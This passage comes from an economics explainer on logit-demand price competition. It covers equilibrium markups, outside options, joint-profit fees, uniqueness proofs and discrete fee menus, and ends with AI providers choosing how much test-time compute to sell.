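| β | Equilibrium fee | Profit of each provider |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.01 |

As β grows, the fee gradually approaches cost and profit approaches zero, which is the Bertrand outcome. At β = 10, a provider that charges 0.50 more than its rival keeps less than 1% of the market, yet the equilibrium fee is still 20% above cost. The fee stays above cost because few customers switch in response to very small gaps. A gap of 0.01 moves only 2.5% of the market, so undercutting by that amount is not worthwhile once the markup has fallen to 0.20.

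As β approaches zero, the equilibrium fee rises without limit. At β = 0 there is no equilibrium, because each provider keeps half the market whatever it charges and can always earn more by raising its fee. Real fees are finite, so the model needs another constraint on fees when β is low.

A fee cap is the simplest restraint. Let the cap be F, and suppose it lies above cost but below c + 2/β. If both providers charge F, the square bracket in the derivative of profit equals 1 − β(F − c)/2, which is positive. Each provider would like to charge more but may not. Charging less doesn't help either, since profit rises with a provider's own fee until the bracket reaches zero, and that happens only above the cap. Both therefore charge F. The equilibrium fee is

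p* = min(F, c + 2/β)

With a unit cost of 1 and a cap of 3, the cap binds whenever β is below 1. At β = 0.5 it lowers the fee from 5 to 3 and each provider's profit from 2 to 1. When β is below 1, the fee does not depend on it, so making customers more sensitive by raising β from 0.2 to 0.8 leaves both providers at the cap. A model with a low cap can therefore make customers' sensitivity seem irrelevant to fees.

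A budget works the same way if it is the same for every customer. When no customer can pay more than F, a provider that charges more sells nothing. Budgets that vary between customers restrain fees more gradually, because each fee increase prices out a few more people.

Customers might also respond to a high fee by using the service less. A footnote in the 1984 working-paper version of Perloff and Salop's *Equilibrium with product differentiation* covers customers whose purchases from their chosen provider fall with its price at a constant elasticity. The fee then does not exceed the monopoly fee, however strong customers' tastes are. For example, if the unit cost is 1 and purchases fall by 3% for each 1% rise in the fee, the monopoly fee is 1.50. At β = 1, two providers charge 1.37, compared with 3 if each customer bought exactly one unit. As β falls to zero, their fee rises only to 1.50.

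### Customers who can buy nothing

An outside option changes the shares but not the first-order condition. Let r be the number of customers who buy nothing for each customer that one provider serves. At equal fees,

r = s_0/s = exp(β(p − a + a_0))

where a is the quality of both services and a_0 that of the outside option. The two providers and the outside option together account for the whole market, so s = 1/(2 + r). Inserting this into the condition gives

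p* = c + (1/β) × [1 + 1/(1 + r)]

which is the equation in Nisan and Zerah. The fee appears on both sides, because r depends on it. The left side rises with the fee and the right side falls, so exactly one common fee satisfies the equation. An exercise in the University of Minnesota's *Homework 1* (2025) has students plot the equivalent pair of curves for a numerical example.

If almost all customers buy from one of the two providers, r is close to zero and the markup is close to 2/β, as in a covered market. If almost all customers buy from neither, r is very large and the markup falls toward 1/β. An outside option can therefore lower the markup by at most half, however attractive it is.

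Even with an outside option, fees grow without limit as β approaches zero. The markup always exceeds 1/β, and with very insensitive customers it is about 1.23/β, which is lower than 2/β but also unbounded. This happens because the logit rule also applies to the choice of buying nothing. When β is low, customers respond weakly to a high fee whether the alternative is the other provider or no provider. If the noise represents taste, the model contains some customers who would pay almost any sum. Perloff and Salop remark that people's assets limit what they can pay, which is a reason to add a cap or a budget to the model even when customers are free to buy nothing.

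### The baseline in studies of pricing software

Most recent work on pricing algorithms starts from the parameter values in the earlier outside-option example, which come from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. With a quality of 2, an outside option worth 0, β = 4 and a unit cost of 1, the equilibrium condition becomes

p = 1 + 0.25 × [1 + 1/(1 + exp(4(p − 2)))]

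We can solve the equation by putting a guess for the fee into the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. Starting from the covered-market fee of 1.50, the guesses go to 1.470 and then settle at 1.473. Each provider serves 47% of customers and earns 0.22, and the remaining 6% buy nothing.

Calvano and colleagues accordingly report a price-cost margin of about 47% of unit cost, which is equivalent to 32% of the fee.

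Researchers often call this fee the competitive one. For instance, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) use "competitive outcome" in *How language model agents reshape price competition* for the equilibrium of the one-shot game, whether or not the goods are identical. With logit demand, this competitive fee can be well above cost, so software that charges 1.47 in the baseline market is not colluding.

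### The joint-profit fee

The other benchmark is the fee that two providers would choose if they maximised their combined profit. In a covered market no such fee exists. Raising both fees by 1 moves no customers and adds 1 to combined profit, so the providers could always gain by going higher. Allowing infinite fees does not solve the problem. Morrow and Skerlos prove that without an outside option, logit shares cannot then be both continuous and single-valued. With β = 1, two fees that grow together split the market evenly if they are equal, but 73 to 27 if one is always 1 higher, so the shares have no single value at infinity.

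With an outside option the joint-profit fee is finite. When both fees rise together, customers have no reason to switch between providers, and the only ones lost are those who stop buying. The combined share, 2s, falls by β × 2s × s_0 per unit of fee, and combined profit peaks where

p − c = 1/(β s_0) = (1/β) × (1 + 2/r)

The two benchmarks differ only in that the equation for a provider acting alone has 1 − s in place of s_0, because that provider also loses customers to its rival. Solving both equations at several temperatures, with the other baseline values unchanged, gives the following fees.

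| μ | β | Equilibrium fee | Joint-profit fee | Equilibrium markup as a share of joint-profit markup | Departing customers who go to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.20 | 1.87 | 23% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 51% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 2.19 | 67% | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.40 | 2.85 | 76% | 40% |

If one provider raises its fee slightly above the equilibrium level, it loses some customers. The last column gives the fraction of them, s/(1 − s), who move to the other provider.

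Competition lowers fees most, relative to joint pricing, when β is high. At β = 10, almost every customer who leaves a provider because of a higher fee goes to its rival. A provider acting alone would lose many customers this way, a loss that two coordinating providers would avoid, so competition removes more than three quarters of the joint-profit markup. At β = 1, most customers who leave give up the service, as they would if both fees rose, so coordination affects fees much less.

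Profits show the same pattern more strongly. Moving from the equilibrium to the joint-profit fee raises each provider's profit from 0.10 to 0.38 at β = 10, from 0.22 to 0.34 at β = 4, and only from 0.40 to 0.43 at β = 1. Providers thus gain most from coordinating when customers compare fees carefully, because fees are already high without coordination when customers' choices are very noisy.

The pattern holds in percentage terms but not in money. The gap between the equilibrium fee and the joint-profit fee is 0.67 at μ = 0.1, narrows to 0.39 at μ = 0.5, and widens to 0.45 at μ = 1. It keeps widening as μ rises further, because both markups grow roughly in proportion to μ and the equilibrium markup levels off at about 84% of the joint-profit one. As μ approaches 0, the equilibrium fee falls to the cost of 1, while the joint-profit fee approaches 2, the full value of the service.

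At μ = 1 the equilibrium fee of 2.40 is higher than the quality of 2, yet 57% of customers buy. If the noise reflects differences in taste, these customers value their provider's service at 2.40 or more. If it reflects error, each of them pays 0.40 more than the service is worth and would be better off buying nothing. The equilibrium fee is the same in either case.

### How much depends on the shape of the noise

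The formula 2/β assumes that the noise in customers' choices has the particular shape behind the logit rule. To see how much this matters, let x be the difference between a customer's two noise terms, measured in money, and let g be its density. Provider 1 wins the customers for whom x, in its favour, exceeds the fee gap p1 − p2. When the fees are equal, a small rise in p1 loses g(0) customers per unit of fee, namely those who were almost exactly indifferent. The gain from those who stay is 1/2 and the loss is (p − c) × g(0), so in a covered market

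p − c = 1 / (2g(0))

Perloff and Salop state this result as the ratio of the cumulative distribution of x to its density, both at zero. In *Online Appendix to "The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms"*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016) instead use the density f of each noise term, which gives a markup of 1/(2∫f²) for two firms. The expressions agree because ∫f² is the density of x at zero, where the two firms tie.

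For logit noise, g(0) is β/4, which brings back the markup of 2/β. Other distributions give other markups even when x has the same standard deviation σ:

| Source of the noise | Distribution of x | g(0) | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tastes | Laplace | 0.71/σ | 0.71σ |
| Gumbel tastes (logit) | logistic | 0.45/σ | 1.10σ |
| Gaussian errors or tastes | normal | 0.40/σ | 1.25σ |
| Customers spread evenly along a line | uniform | 0.29/σ | 1.73σ |

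The Gaussian row matches the result in *A Simple Model of Bertrand Duopoly with Noisy Prices* (Kaminski and Latek, 2012). In that model, customers choose between identical services, such as two mobile phone contracts, without knowing exactly how they will use them. Each customer calculates both bills for a sample of usage patterns and picks the contract that seems cheaper. If the errors in the estimated difference between the bills have a standard deviation of 10 a month, two companies with equal costs each charge 12.53 a month above cost. Sampling four times as many usage patterns would halve both the standard deviation and the markup.

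The uniform row comes from Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of two shops at the ends of a street, where customers pay a travel cost of t per unit of distance. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) derive an equilibrium fee of c + t for this model. The general formula also gives c + t, because the difference in travel costs is spread evenly between −t and t, which makes g(0) equal to 1/(2t).

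The highest markup in the table is almost two and a half times the lowest, so an analyst who knew only how widely customers' relative valuations vary could be badly wrong about the fee. The markup depends on how many customers are close to indifferent between the two providers. Exponential tastes produce many such customers and a few with very strong preferences. Those few add a lot to the standard deviation but do not switch when a provider raises its fee slightly.

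More noise always raises the fee if it stretches the whole distribution, because doubling every taste difference halves g(0). This is Perloff and Salop's first proposition. Their own β multiplies tastes, so it corresponds to the temperature μ. They add that spreading out valuations in other ways need not raise the fee. In the table, for example, exponential tastes with a σ of 1.5 give a markup of 1.06, slightly less than the 1.10 from logit noise with a σ of 1.

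Distributions that are hard to tell apart in share data can imply noticeably different fees, because the equilibrium fee depends on the slope of the share curve where the two fees are equal. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.70μ nearly reproduces the logit shares, but its share curve is slightly flatter at that point, so the markup is 2.13μ instead of 2μ, about 7% higher.

### Exponential tastes and exponential waiting times

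Two models that use exponential distributions lead to different fees. In the race between providers described earlier, the waiting times are exponential and the shares are exactly logit, so the markup is 2/β. In the model with exponential tastes, customers compare both offers at once, and the amount of money by which they value each service above some minimum follows an exponential distribution. If this distribution has rate λ, then g(0) = λ/2 and the markup is 1/λ. Perloff and Salop print the markup as λ, but their general formula gives 1/λ for this distribution, and only 1/λ is measured in money.

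When β = λ = 1, a provider that charges 1 less than its rival gets 73% of customers in the race and 82% with exponential tastes. The equilibrium fee is c + 2 in the race and c + 1 with exponential tastes.

Both models have a constant hazard rate, measured per unit of time in the race and per unit of money with exponential tastes. When the more expensive provider raises its fee slightly, it loses the same proportion of its remaining customers, λ per unit of fee, however large the fee gap already is. Under the logit rule that proportion is β(1 − s), where s is the provider's share, so it rises as the share shrinks. The constant rate also makes the markup of 1/λ independent of the number of providers.

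### When some customers see no difference

The general formula assumes that x has a smooth density around zero. Perloff and Salop show that an equilibrium with equal fees may not exist if a sizeable group of customers regards the two services as identical. Suppose 20% of customers do, while the other 80% follow the logit rule with β = 1, and unit cost is 1. If both providers charge 3, each earns 1. If one cuts its fee to 2.99, it wins the whole indifferent group and earns 1.20. A small cut raises profit in the same way at any common fee above cost. Charging cost is not an equilibrium either, because if one provider does so, the other can charge 2.28, lose the indifferent customers and still earn 0.22 from the rest.

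## Why the game has one equilibrium and how providers reach it

Two identical providers in a covered market charge c + 2/β. To show that no other pair of fees is an equilibrium, and that providers can reach this one by trial and response, we take the logarithm of profit. At any fee above cost, the fee that maximises profit also maximises its logarithm, which turns a product into a sum:

log π_1 = log(p1 − c) + log s_1

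The slope of this expression with respect to the provider's own fee is

1/(p1 − c) − β(1 − s_1)

The second derivative of log profit with respect to p1 is −1/(p1 − c)² − β²s_1(1 − s_1). Both terms are negative, so log profit is concave in the provider's own fee, and the provider has exactly one best response to each fee its rival sets.

Differentiating the slope with respect to the rival's fee instead gives β²s_1s_2, which is positive. When the rival charges more, provider 1 has a larger share, which supports a larger markup, so it gains more (or loses less) from raising its own fee. Economists call such fees strategic complements. Because the cross-derivative is the same for both providers, the game also has a potential function, a single function of both fees that rises whenever either provider makes a profitable change to its fee.

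### The slope of the best response

If the rival's fee rises slightly, provider 1 must adjust its own fee to keep the slope of log profit at zero. The size of the adjustment is the cross-derivative divided by the size of the own second derivative:

dp1/dp2 = β²s_1s_2 / [1/(p1 − c)² + β²s_1(1 − s_1)]

At a best response 1/(p1 − c) equals β(1 − s_1), so the denominator simplifies to β²(1 − s_1). In a covered market s_2 is 1 − s_1, which leaves

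dp1/dp2 = s_1

The slope of a provider's best response equals its market share. If its rival raises its fee slightly, a provider with 50% of the market raises its own fee by 50% as much, and one with 90% raises it by 90% as much.

The two best-response curves cross exactly once, even if the providers differ in cost or quality. Because a provider's market share is always below one, its best response rises by only a fraction of any increase in its rival's fee. If provider 1 raises its fee slightly, provider 2's best response rises by a fraction of that amount, and provider 1's best response to provider 2's new fee rises by a fraction of that fraction. This final response therefore rises more slowly than provider 1's starting fee, so the two can be equal at only one value. They must be equal somewhere, because the final response is above the starting fee when provider 1 starts at cost and below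 it when provider 1 starts at a very high fee.

With an outside option, the slope is s_1 × s_2/(1 − s_1), the provider's share times the fraction of its departing customers who go to the rival. In the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, the slope is about 0.42 (0.47 × 0.89), so the curves still cross only once.

The proof concerns finite fees. Morrow and Skerlos show that if infinite fees are allowed in a covered market, both providers charging them is always an equilibrium. A provider whose rival charges an infinite fee keeps every customer at any finite fee, so it can always earn more by raising its fee.

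### The best response in closed form

In a covered market with equal quality, 1/(1 − s_1) equals 1 + exp(β(p2 − p1)). The first-order condition then says that

β(p1 − c) − 1 = exp(β(p2 − p1))

Call the left side w. Replacing p1 on the right with c + (1 + w)/β and rearranging gives

w × exp(w) = exp(β(p2 − c) − 1)

The unknown w now appears only on the left, where the Lambert W function can isolate it: for any positive number y, W(y) is the number w that satisfies w × exp(w) = y. For example, W(e) = 1, because 1 × exp(1) = e. Standard mathematical software can evaluate the function. The best response is

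p1 = c + (1/β) × [1 + W(exp(β(p2 − c) − 1))]

If the rival charges c + 2/β, the argument of W is e, so W is 1 and the best response is also c + 2/β.

Aravindakshan and Ratchford derive the version with an outside option. In the notation used here, the argument of W becomes

exp(β(a_1 − c_1) − 1) / [exp(βa_0) + exp(β(a_2 − p2))]

The provider's share at its best response is W/(1 + W). As the rival's fee grows, the last term vanishes and the best response approaches the monopoly fee, which is 1.80 in the baseline market. No rival fee would lead a provider there to charge more.

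### A sequence of replies

In a covered market with β = 1 and a unit cost of zero, the equilibrium fee is 2. If provider 2 charges 3, provider 1's best response is 2.56. Provider 2 then responds with 2.30, provider 1 with 2.15, and the fees continue to fall toward 2. The table also shows the replies to a rival that starts by charging its unit cost.

| Reply | Starting from a fee of 3 | Starting from a fee of 0 |
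|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Near the equilibrium fee of 2, each provider has about half the market, so each reply roughly halves the distance to 2. Progress is slower when fees are far from 2. The best response to a fee of 50 is 46.19, at which the provider wins 98% of customers, so the slope of the best-response curve there is close to one. Starting from 50, it takes 18 replies to bring the fee down to about 3.

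The providers need not take turns to reach equilibrium. If one starts at 3 and the other at 0 and both respond at the same time, the first charges 1.28, 2.30, 1.84 and 2.08 in the next four rounds, while the second charges 2.56, 1.67, 2.15 and 1.92. Each fee alternates above and below 2 but gets closer to it each round.

Aravindakshan and Ratchford solve an example with unequal firms by finding where the two best-response curves intersect. Firm 1 has a unit cost of 10 and firm 2 a unit cost of 12. Before noise, customers get utility of 5 − 0.5p1 from firm 1's product, 6 − 0.6p2 from firm 2's and 0 from buying nothing, where p1 and p2 are the firms' fees. The equilibrium fees are 12.515 and 13.799. At these fees the firms serve only 21% and 7% of customers, so they hardly compete with each other. If firm 2 raised its fee by 1, firm 1 would raise its own by only about 0.02. The fees therefore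 converge quickly. If firm 2 starts at its cost of 12, firm 1 responds with 12.45, and firm 2 then responds with 13.80, which matches its equilibrium fee to two decimal places.

### Providers who reason or learn

At each step of such a sequence, each provider wrongly expects its rival's fee to stay the same. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, object that this assumption attributes "extreme foolishness" to the players. They show that the outcome does not depend on it in a large class of games with strategic complements, which includes logit pricing when profits are expressed in logarithms.

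Providers can reach the equilibrium by reasoning alone, without any history of past fees. A fee is dominated if some other fee earns more whatever the rival charges. In the baseline market, if a provider expects its rival to charge at least the unit cost of 1, the dominated fees are those below 1.32, its best response to a fee of 1, and those above the monopoly fee of 1.80. If both providers know this, each can expect the other to stay between 1.32 and 1.80, which rules out fees outside 1.41 to 1.61. The next two rounds of this reasoning narrow the range to 1.45 to 1.53 and then 1.46 to 1.50. Only the equilibrium fee of 1.47 survives every round.

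In a covered market this reasoning needs a ceiling on fees, because without one a provider could justify any high fee by expecting an even higher one from its rival. Milgrom and Roberts restrict each fee to between unit cost and some upper limit. Any limit above the equilibrium fee leads to the same result.

When only one fee per provider survives, the game has no other equilibria, including those in which providers draw their fees at random. Milgrom and Roberts show that providers also reach this equilibrium by learning, from any starting point, as long as each eventually chooses fees that it could justify by the range of fees charged recently. This covers a provider that responds to its rival's last fee, one that responds to the whole record of past fees, and one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

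The condition does exclude some behaviour. With β = 1 and a unit cost of 1, two providers that both keep charging 4 violate it, because the best response to 4 is 3.56. A provider that, to keep its rival's fee high, gives up the extra profit from charging 3.56 is not adaptive in Milgrom and Roberts' sense, so their theorem does not imply that its fee will fall.

Strategic complementarity alone guarantees only that there is a lowest and a highest equilibrium, which may differ. Milgrom and Roberts add an argument that logit demand gives a single equilibrium for any number of firms. If there were two, some firm's fee would differ the most between them. In the equilibrium where that fee is higher, the firm's markup is larger, but its share is no larger, because no rival's fee rises by more. The first-order condition, 1/(p − c) = β(1 − s), therefore cannot hold in both equilibria, since moving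 to the higher fee lowers the left side but not the right.

Milgrom and Roberts also show that a rise in one firm's unit cost raises every firm's fee. All of this assumes that fees can vary continuously. If firms can choose only from widely spaced fees, the game can have several equilibria.

### Other distributions of taste

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Imperfect Competition*, prove that a price equilibrium exists for a much wider range of tastes, with any number of firms and products that differ in many attributes. Their framework covers both random utility models and location models such as Hotelling's. They give separate, stronger conditions for the equilibrium to be unique.

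In a covered duopoly, provider 1's share is the probability that x, the difference between a customer's two noise terms, exceeds the fee gap. If the logarithm of the density of x is concave, the logarithm of this share is too, so log profit has a single peak. (Caplin and Nalebuff rely on theorems by Prékopa and Borell that extend such results to many dimensions.) Because the share depends only on the fee gap, the concavity of its logarithm also makes fees strategic complements.

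The logistic, normal, Laplace and uniform distributions have this property, so the markups given for them earlier are genuine equilibria. The distribution of x in the market where 20% of customers saw no difference between the services does not have it, because it has a spike at zero. Mixing customers with different values of β can also destroy the property.

### Costs that rise with volume

The argument from log profit assumes a constant unit cost. In *Linear Convergence of Tatônnement in a Bertrand Oligopoly*, Gallego, Huh and colleagues (2006) allow each additional customer to cost more than the last. Their examples include a firm with a fixed stock that buys emergency supplies at a premium when it runs out, and a service with a limited queue that pays extra to have someone else serve the overflow. In both cases, every customer still gets served, as the share formula requires.

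The logit first-order condition keeps its form, but marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, replaces unit cost. Suppose marginal cost rises steadily from 1 for the first customer to 2 for the last. Two identical providers each serve half the market, where marginal cost is 1.50, and with β = 1 they charge 3.50.

To prove uniqueness, Gallego and colleagues give each firm an attraction, which for logit with equal quality is exp(−βp_i). A firm's share is its attraction divided by the two firms' total attraction. For any given total, each firm would want one particular share, and that share falls as the total rises. In a covered market the desired shares must add up to one. Their sum falls steadily as the total rises, so it equals one at only one value of the total.

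They also prove that simultaneous best responses converge to the equilibrium at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. In the journal version, *Price Competition with the Attraction Demand Model*, they say that to their knowledge no earlier paper had proved uniqueness with both nonlinear demand and nonlinear costs. The theorem does not cover economies of scale, where each additional customer costs less than the last.

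Their conditions also apply to the power form of demand, where attraction is p^(−γ). For two firms in a covered market, they reduce to γ > 2, the same limit as in the formula for the equal fee.

### Sensitivity that changes with the fee

Morrow and Skerlos let customers' sensitivity vary with the fee, where β(p) is the sensitivity at fee p and μ(p) = 1/β(p) is the corresponding temperature. With an outside option and constant unit costs, their conditions for an equilibrium amount to two limits on μ(p). It must rise by less than 1 for each unit increase in the fee, and at high fees it must stay below a fixed fraction (less than one) of the fee.

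Plain logit satisfies both conditions because its temperature is constant. Under the power form, μ(p) = p/γ, so both hold when γ exceeds 1. This requirement is weaker than in a covered market, where γ must exceed 2, because customers' option not to buy also restrains fees. When γ is 1 or less, no finite fee maximises profit.

The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium but does not rule out others. Its proof does show that each firm has only one best response to its rivals' fees. Wherever a firm's profit is flat with respect to all its fees, it curves downward in every direction, so every such point is a local maximum. There can be only one, because two local maxima would require another flat point between them that is not a maximum.

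### Firms with several products

Most of these proofs fail when a firm can sell more than one product, but the result still holds. In the earlier example, a provider lists its service under a second brand in a covered market with β = 1 and no costs. In equilibrium it charges 2.26 for each brand while its rival charges 1.79, and its two brands have a combined share of 56%. It earns 1.26 and its rival earns 0.79, whereas each earns 1 when both have a single brand.

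Milgrom and Roberts call a game supermodular when complementarity holds both between players and among each player's own choices. For a firm with two brands, raising one fee must therefore always make raising the other more attractive. If the provider charges 3 for both brands while its rival stays at 1.79, a small increase in the first brand's fee reduces profit at a rate of 0.16 per unit. If the second brand's fee rises to 4, the same increase reduces profit at a rate of 0.22, so the condition fails. Some of the second brand's customers have moved to the first, so the provider now overcharges more people there. Its overall profit is also lower, which makes it less worthwhile to risk losing a customer to the rival.

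Customers who leave the first brand are also less likely to choose the second, now that it costs 4, so the provider recovers less of what it loses.

Sándor (2004), in *On Price Equilibrium with Multi-Product Firms*, proves that complementarity fails in this way arbitrarily close to the equilibrium fees, even in logarithms, so restricting fees to a narrow range around them does not restore it. Nocke and Schutz (2017), in *Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly*, show that Caplin and Nalebuff's approach also does not extend to multi-product firms, because a firm's profit can fall and then rise again as it changes several fees together.

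The game still has one equilibrium when a firm sells several products, because the first-order conditions give all of them the same markup, 1/[β(1 − S)], where S is the firm's combined share. With a common markup, two identical brands attract exactly as many customers as one brand whose quality is higher by μ log 2, or 0.69 at β = 1. Two firms that choose markups are therefore playing the single-product game with unequal quality, which has one equilibrium. Nocke and Schutz show that under logit demand, a single number per firm summarizes everything about its products that matters for competition.

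Sándor proves that exactly one equilibrium exists for any number of firms and any mix of products, provided that customers have the option of buying nothing. He uses a fixed-point theorem to show that only one set of fees satisfies all the first-order conditions, then checks that each firm's fees are its best response. *On price equilibrium with multi-product firms* (Konovalov and Sándor, 2010) covers both logit and CES demand. Nocke and Schutz study a broader family of demand systems that includes both, and prove existence under weak conditions and uniqueness under stronger ones.

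Equal markups are also a reason to doubt the model for firms with a wide range of products. A firm that sells a basic service that costs 1 per unit and a premium one that costs 100 would add the same markup to both. Morrow and Skerlos find that if customers become more sensitive to price as fees rise, the more valued product must even have the lower markup. They conclude that price competition with logit demand cannot adequately describe how such firms set prices.

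## Fees chosen from a short list, and sellers who make errors

Many sellers choose from a few round prices instead of a continuous range, so the pricing game becomes a small table of payoffs. Suppose two identical providers in a covered market have no costs, and each can charge either 2 or 3. Under the logit rule, a provider earns the following profit.

| Own fee | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 3 |
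|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2/(1 + exp(−β)) |
| 3 | 3/(1 + exp(β)) | 1.50 |

If the rival charges 2, a provider that matches it earns 1. Charging 3 earns more only if exp(β) is less than 2, so the first threshold is β = log 2, or 0.69. If the rival charges 3, a provider that matches it earns 1.50. Charging 2 earns more only if exp(β) is greater than 3, so the second threshold is log 3, or 1.10.

| β | Profit from charging 3 against 2 (matching earns 1) | Profit from charging 2 against 3 (matching earns 1.50) | Equilibrium |
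|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.24 | both charge 3 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.46 | both charge 2, or both charge 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 1.64 | both charge 2 |

When β is below 0.69, the high fee is dominant, meaning it earns more whatever the rival charges. When β is above 1.10, the low fee is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each provider earns 1 but would earn 1.50 if both charged 3. Between these values, each provider does best to match its rival, so it is an equilibrium for both to charge the high fee or for both to charge the low fee.

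Of the two equilibria, the one in which both providers charge 2 is safer. At β = 1, a provider that charges 3 earns 0.04 more than it would by charging 2 if its rival charges 3, but 0.19 less if its rival charges 2. It should therefore charge 3 only if it believes its rival is at least 84% likely to do the same.

### Other margins and finer menus

Let m_L and m_H be the margins at the low and high fees, and let g be the gap between them. The same two comparisons give the general thresholds:

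lower threshold = (1/g) × log[(2m_H − m_L)/m_L]

upper threshold = (1/g) × log[m_H/(2m_L − m_H)]

The upper threshold exists only if the high margin is less than twice the low one. Otherwise half the market at the high margin is worth at least as much as the whole market at the low margin, so undercutting never raises profit. With a unit cost of 1, for example, fees of 2 and 3 leave margins of 1 and 2, and both providers charging 3 is an equilibrium at every β. Unit cost had no effect on the equilibrium markup when fees were continuous, but with a fixed menu it can determine which fee the providers choose.

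The continuous game has only one equilibrium. At β = 1 and zero cost, both providers charge 2. If one provider charged 3, the other would respond with 2.56 and earn 1.56, but 2.56 is not on the menu. Charging 2 would earn only 1.46, so the provider stays at 3 and earns 1.50. A coarse menu can therefore keep fees high without any agreement between the providers, because the only available cut is too large.

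A longer menu has the same property. Suppose the available fees are evenly spaced, g apart, and both providers have a margin of m. Neither gains by moving up or down one step if

2g/(exp(βg) − 1) ≤ m ≤ 2g/(1 − exp(−βg))

Larger moves need no separate check, because profit has a single peak in a provider's own fee. The two limits differ by exactly 2g for every β. A menu that covers this range therefore has two equilibria with equal fees, or three if the limits are on the menu. With whole-number fees, no costs and β = 1, the limits are 1.16 and 3.16, so equal fees of 2 and equal fees of 3 are both equilibria. With fees in steps of 0.01, the equilibria are 2.00 and 2.01, a difference that hardly matters. As β grows without limit, the range approaches 0 to 2g, which agrees with the bound of two price steps that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved for Bertrand sellers.

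### Why some pair of fees is always stable

Not every game has an equilibrium in which players make definite choices. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, one player always wants to change. A potential function rules this out for logit pricing. Write V_i = a_i − p_i for the value that provider i offers, its quality minus its fee. The logarithm of its profit is

log π_i = log(p_i − c_i) + βV_i − log D

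where D is the logit denominator, exp(βV_1) + exp(βV_2), plus a term for the outside option if there is one. Both providers have the same D. Now define

Φ = log(p_1 − c_1) + log(p_2 − c_2) + βV_1 + βV_2 − log D

When provider 1 changes its fee, provider 2's margin and value stay the same, so the change in Φ equals the change in provider 1's log profit. The same holds when provider 2 changes its fee. A finite menu has finitely many pairs of fees, so Φ reaches its maximum at one of them. At that pair, neither provider can raise its profit by changing only its own fee, since that would raise Φ above its maximum. So there is always an equilibrium in which each provider charges one definite fee, even if the providers differ in cost or quality. The proof requires every fee on the menu to be above cost, because the logarithm of a zero margin is undefined.

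With fees of 2 and 3, quality set to zero and β = 1, the potential Φ is −1.31 when both providers charge 2, −1.50 when both charge 3 and −1.52 when their fees differ. If the fees differ, either provider gains by matching the other, and the fees then stay at whichever matching pair they reach. Φ is highest when both charge 2, but the providers' combined profit is highest when both charge 3, so a higher potential does not imply a higher combined profit.

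The potential also guarantees that providers reach an equilibrium if they change fees one at a time and only when the change raises their own profit. Every such change raises Φ, so no pair of fees can recur, and because the list is finite, the changes must end. If providers change fees simultaneously, they may never settle. At β = 1, if one provider charges 2 and the other 3, each responds by copying the other's last fee, so they swap fees every round. Simultaneous replies do converge when fees are continuous.

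### AI providers that choose how much compute to use

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove this result for any number of AI providers that choose how much computation to use for each query. A provider can, for example, generate several answers and deliver the best one, a method called best-of-n sampling. This is one kind of test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses while answering. Users pay for all of this computation, including the answers the provider doesn't deliver.

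Each provider in the model chooses a compute level from a finite list, and its price per unit of compute is fixed. A higher level raises the bill, the provider's margin and the average quality of the answers. Users compare quality minus price across providers, as in the logit rule used here, and may also abstain. Each level on the list therefore sets both a fee and a quality.

The potential has the form given above, with one term per provider, so an equilibrium exists and providers reach it by making profitable changes one at a time. When every user takes the best offer, a different potential is needed, because all providers but one earn nothing and their log profits are undefined. Artola Velasco and colleagues add the logarithm of the winner's margin to a large constant times the second-highest value on offer. When a losing provider takes over the market, the old winner's offer becomes the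 second-best, so this potential rises too.

In that perfectly rational case, the provider able to offer the highest value serves everyone. More compute means a larger margin, so this provider offers less value than it could and chooses the highest compute level at which it still beats the best offer any rival could make. A further theorem shows that above some finite β, every equilibrium under the logit rule is also an equilibrium with perfectly rational users. In the game with fees of 2 and 3, this threshold is log 3. The theorem gives no general value for the threshold, because it depends on the providers' costs, prices and qualities.

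A numerical example from the paper shows how providers can have an incentive to overuse compute. Provider 1 can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. Provider 2 can answer with 50% accuracy at a cost of $0.50 or with 95% accuracy at a cost of $10. Both charge 25% above cost, and users value each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. Provider 1 offers more value than its rival at either level, so perfectly rational users always choose it. It earns $0.06 per query at the low level and $0.25 at the high level, so it chooses the high level, even though this reduces the total benefit to users and providers from $1.15 to $0.80 per query. Noisier users would not change this choice. If everyone buys, provider 1 has at least half the market at any β, so it earns an average of at least $0.125 per query in the market at the high level, compared with at most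 about $0.06 at the low level.

Artola Velasco and colleagues also simulated markets using measured accuracy, typical token prices and the same 25% addition to cost. They report inefficiency of up to 19%, a figure that comes from a simulation with the logit rule rather than perfectly rational users. In that simulation, nine providers each served a different Llama or Qwen model without special reasoning training. The models answered questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by best-of-n sampling with up to 64 answers. The price of anarchy, the highest achievable welfare divided by welfare in equilibrium, was 1.19, so 16% of the achievable welfare was lost. In a market of three reasoning models, the inefficiency was only about 0.6%.

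Users in the simulation were fairly noisy in their choices, even though a β of 1,000 sounds close to perfect rationality. β is measured per dollar, and users got an average value of about half a cent per query. If one provider offered a tenth of a cent more than another, the odds in its favour were only 2.7 to 1.

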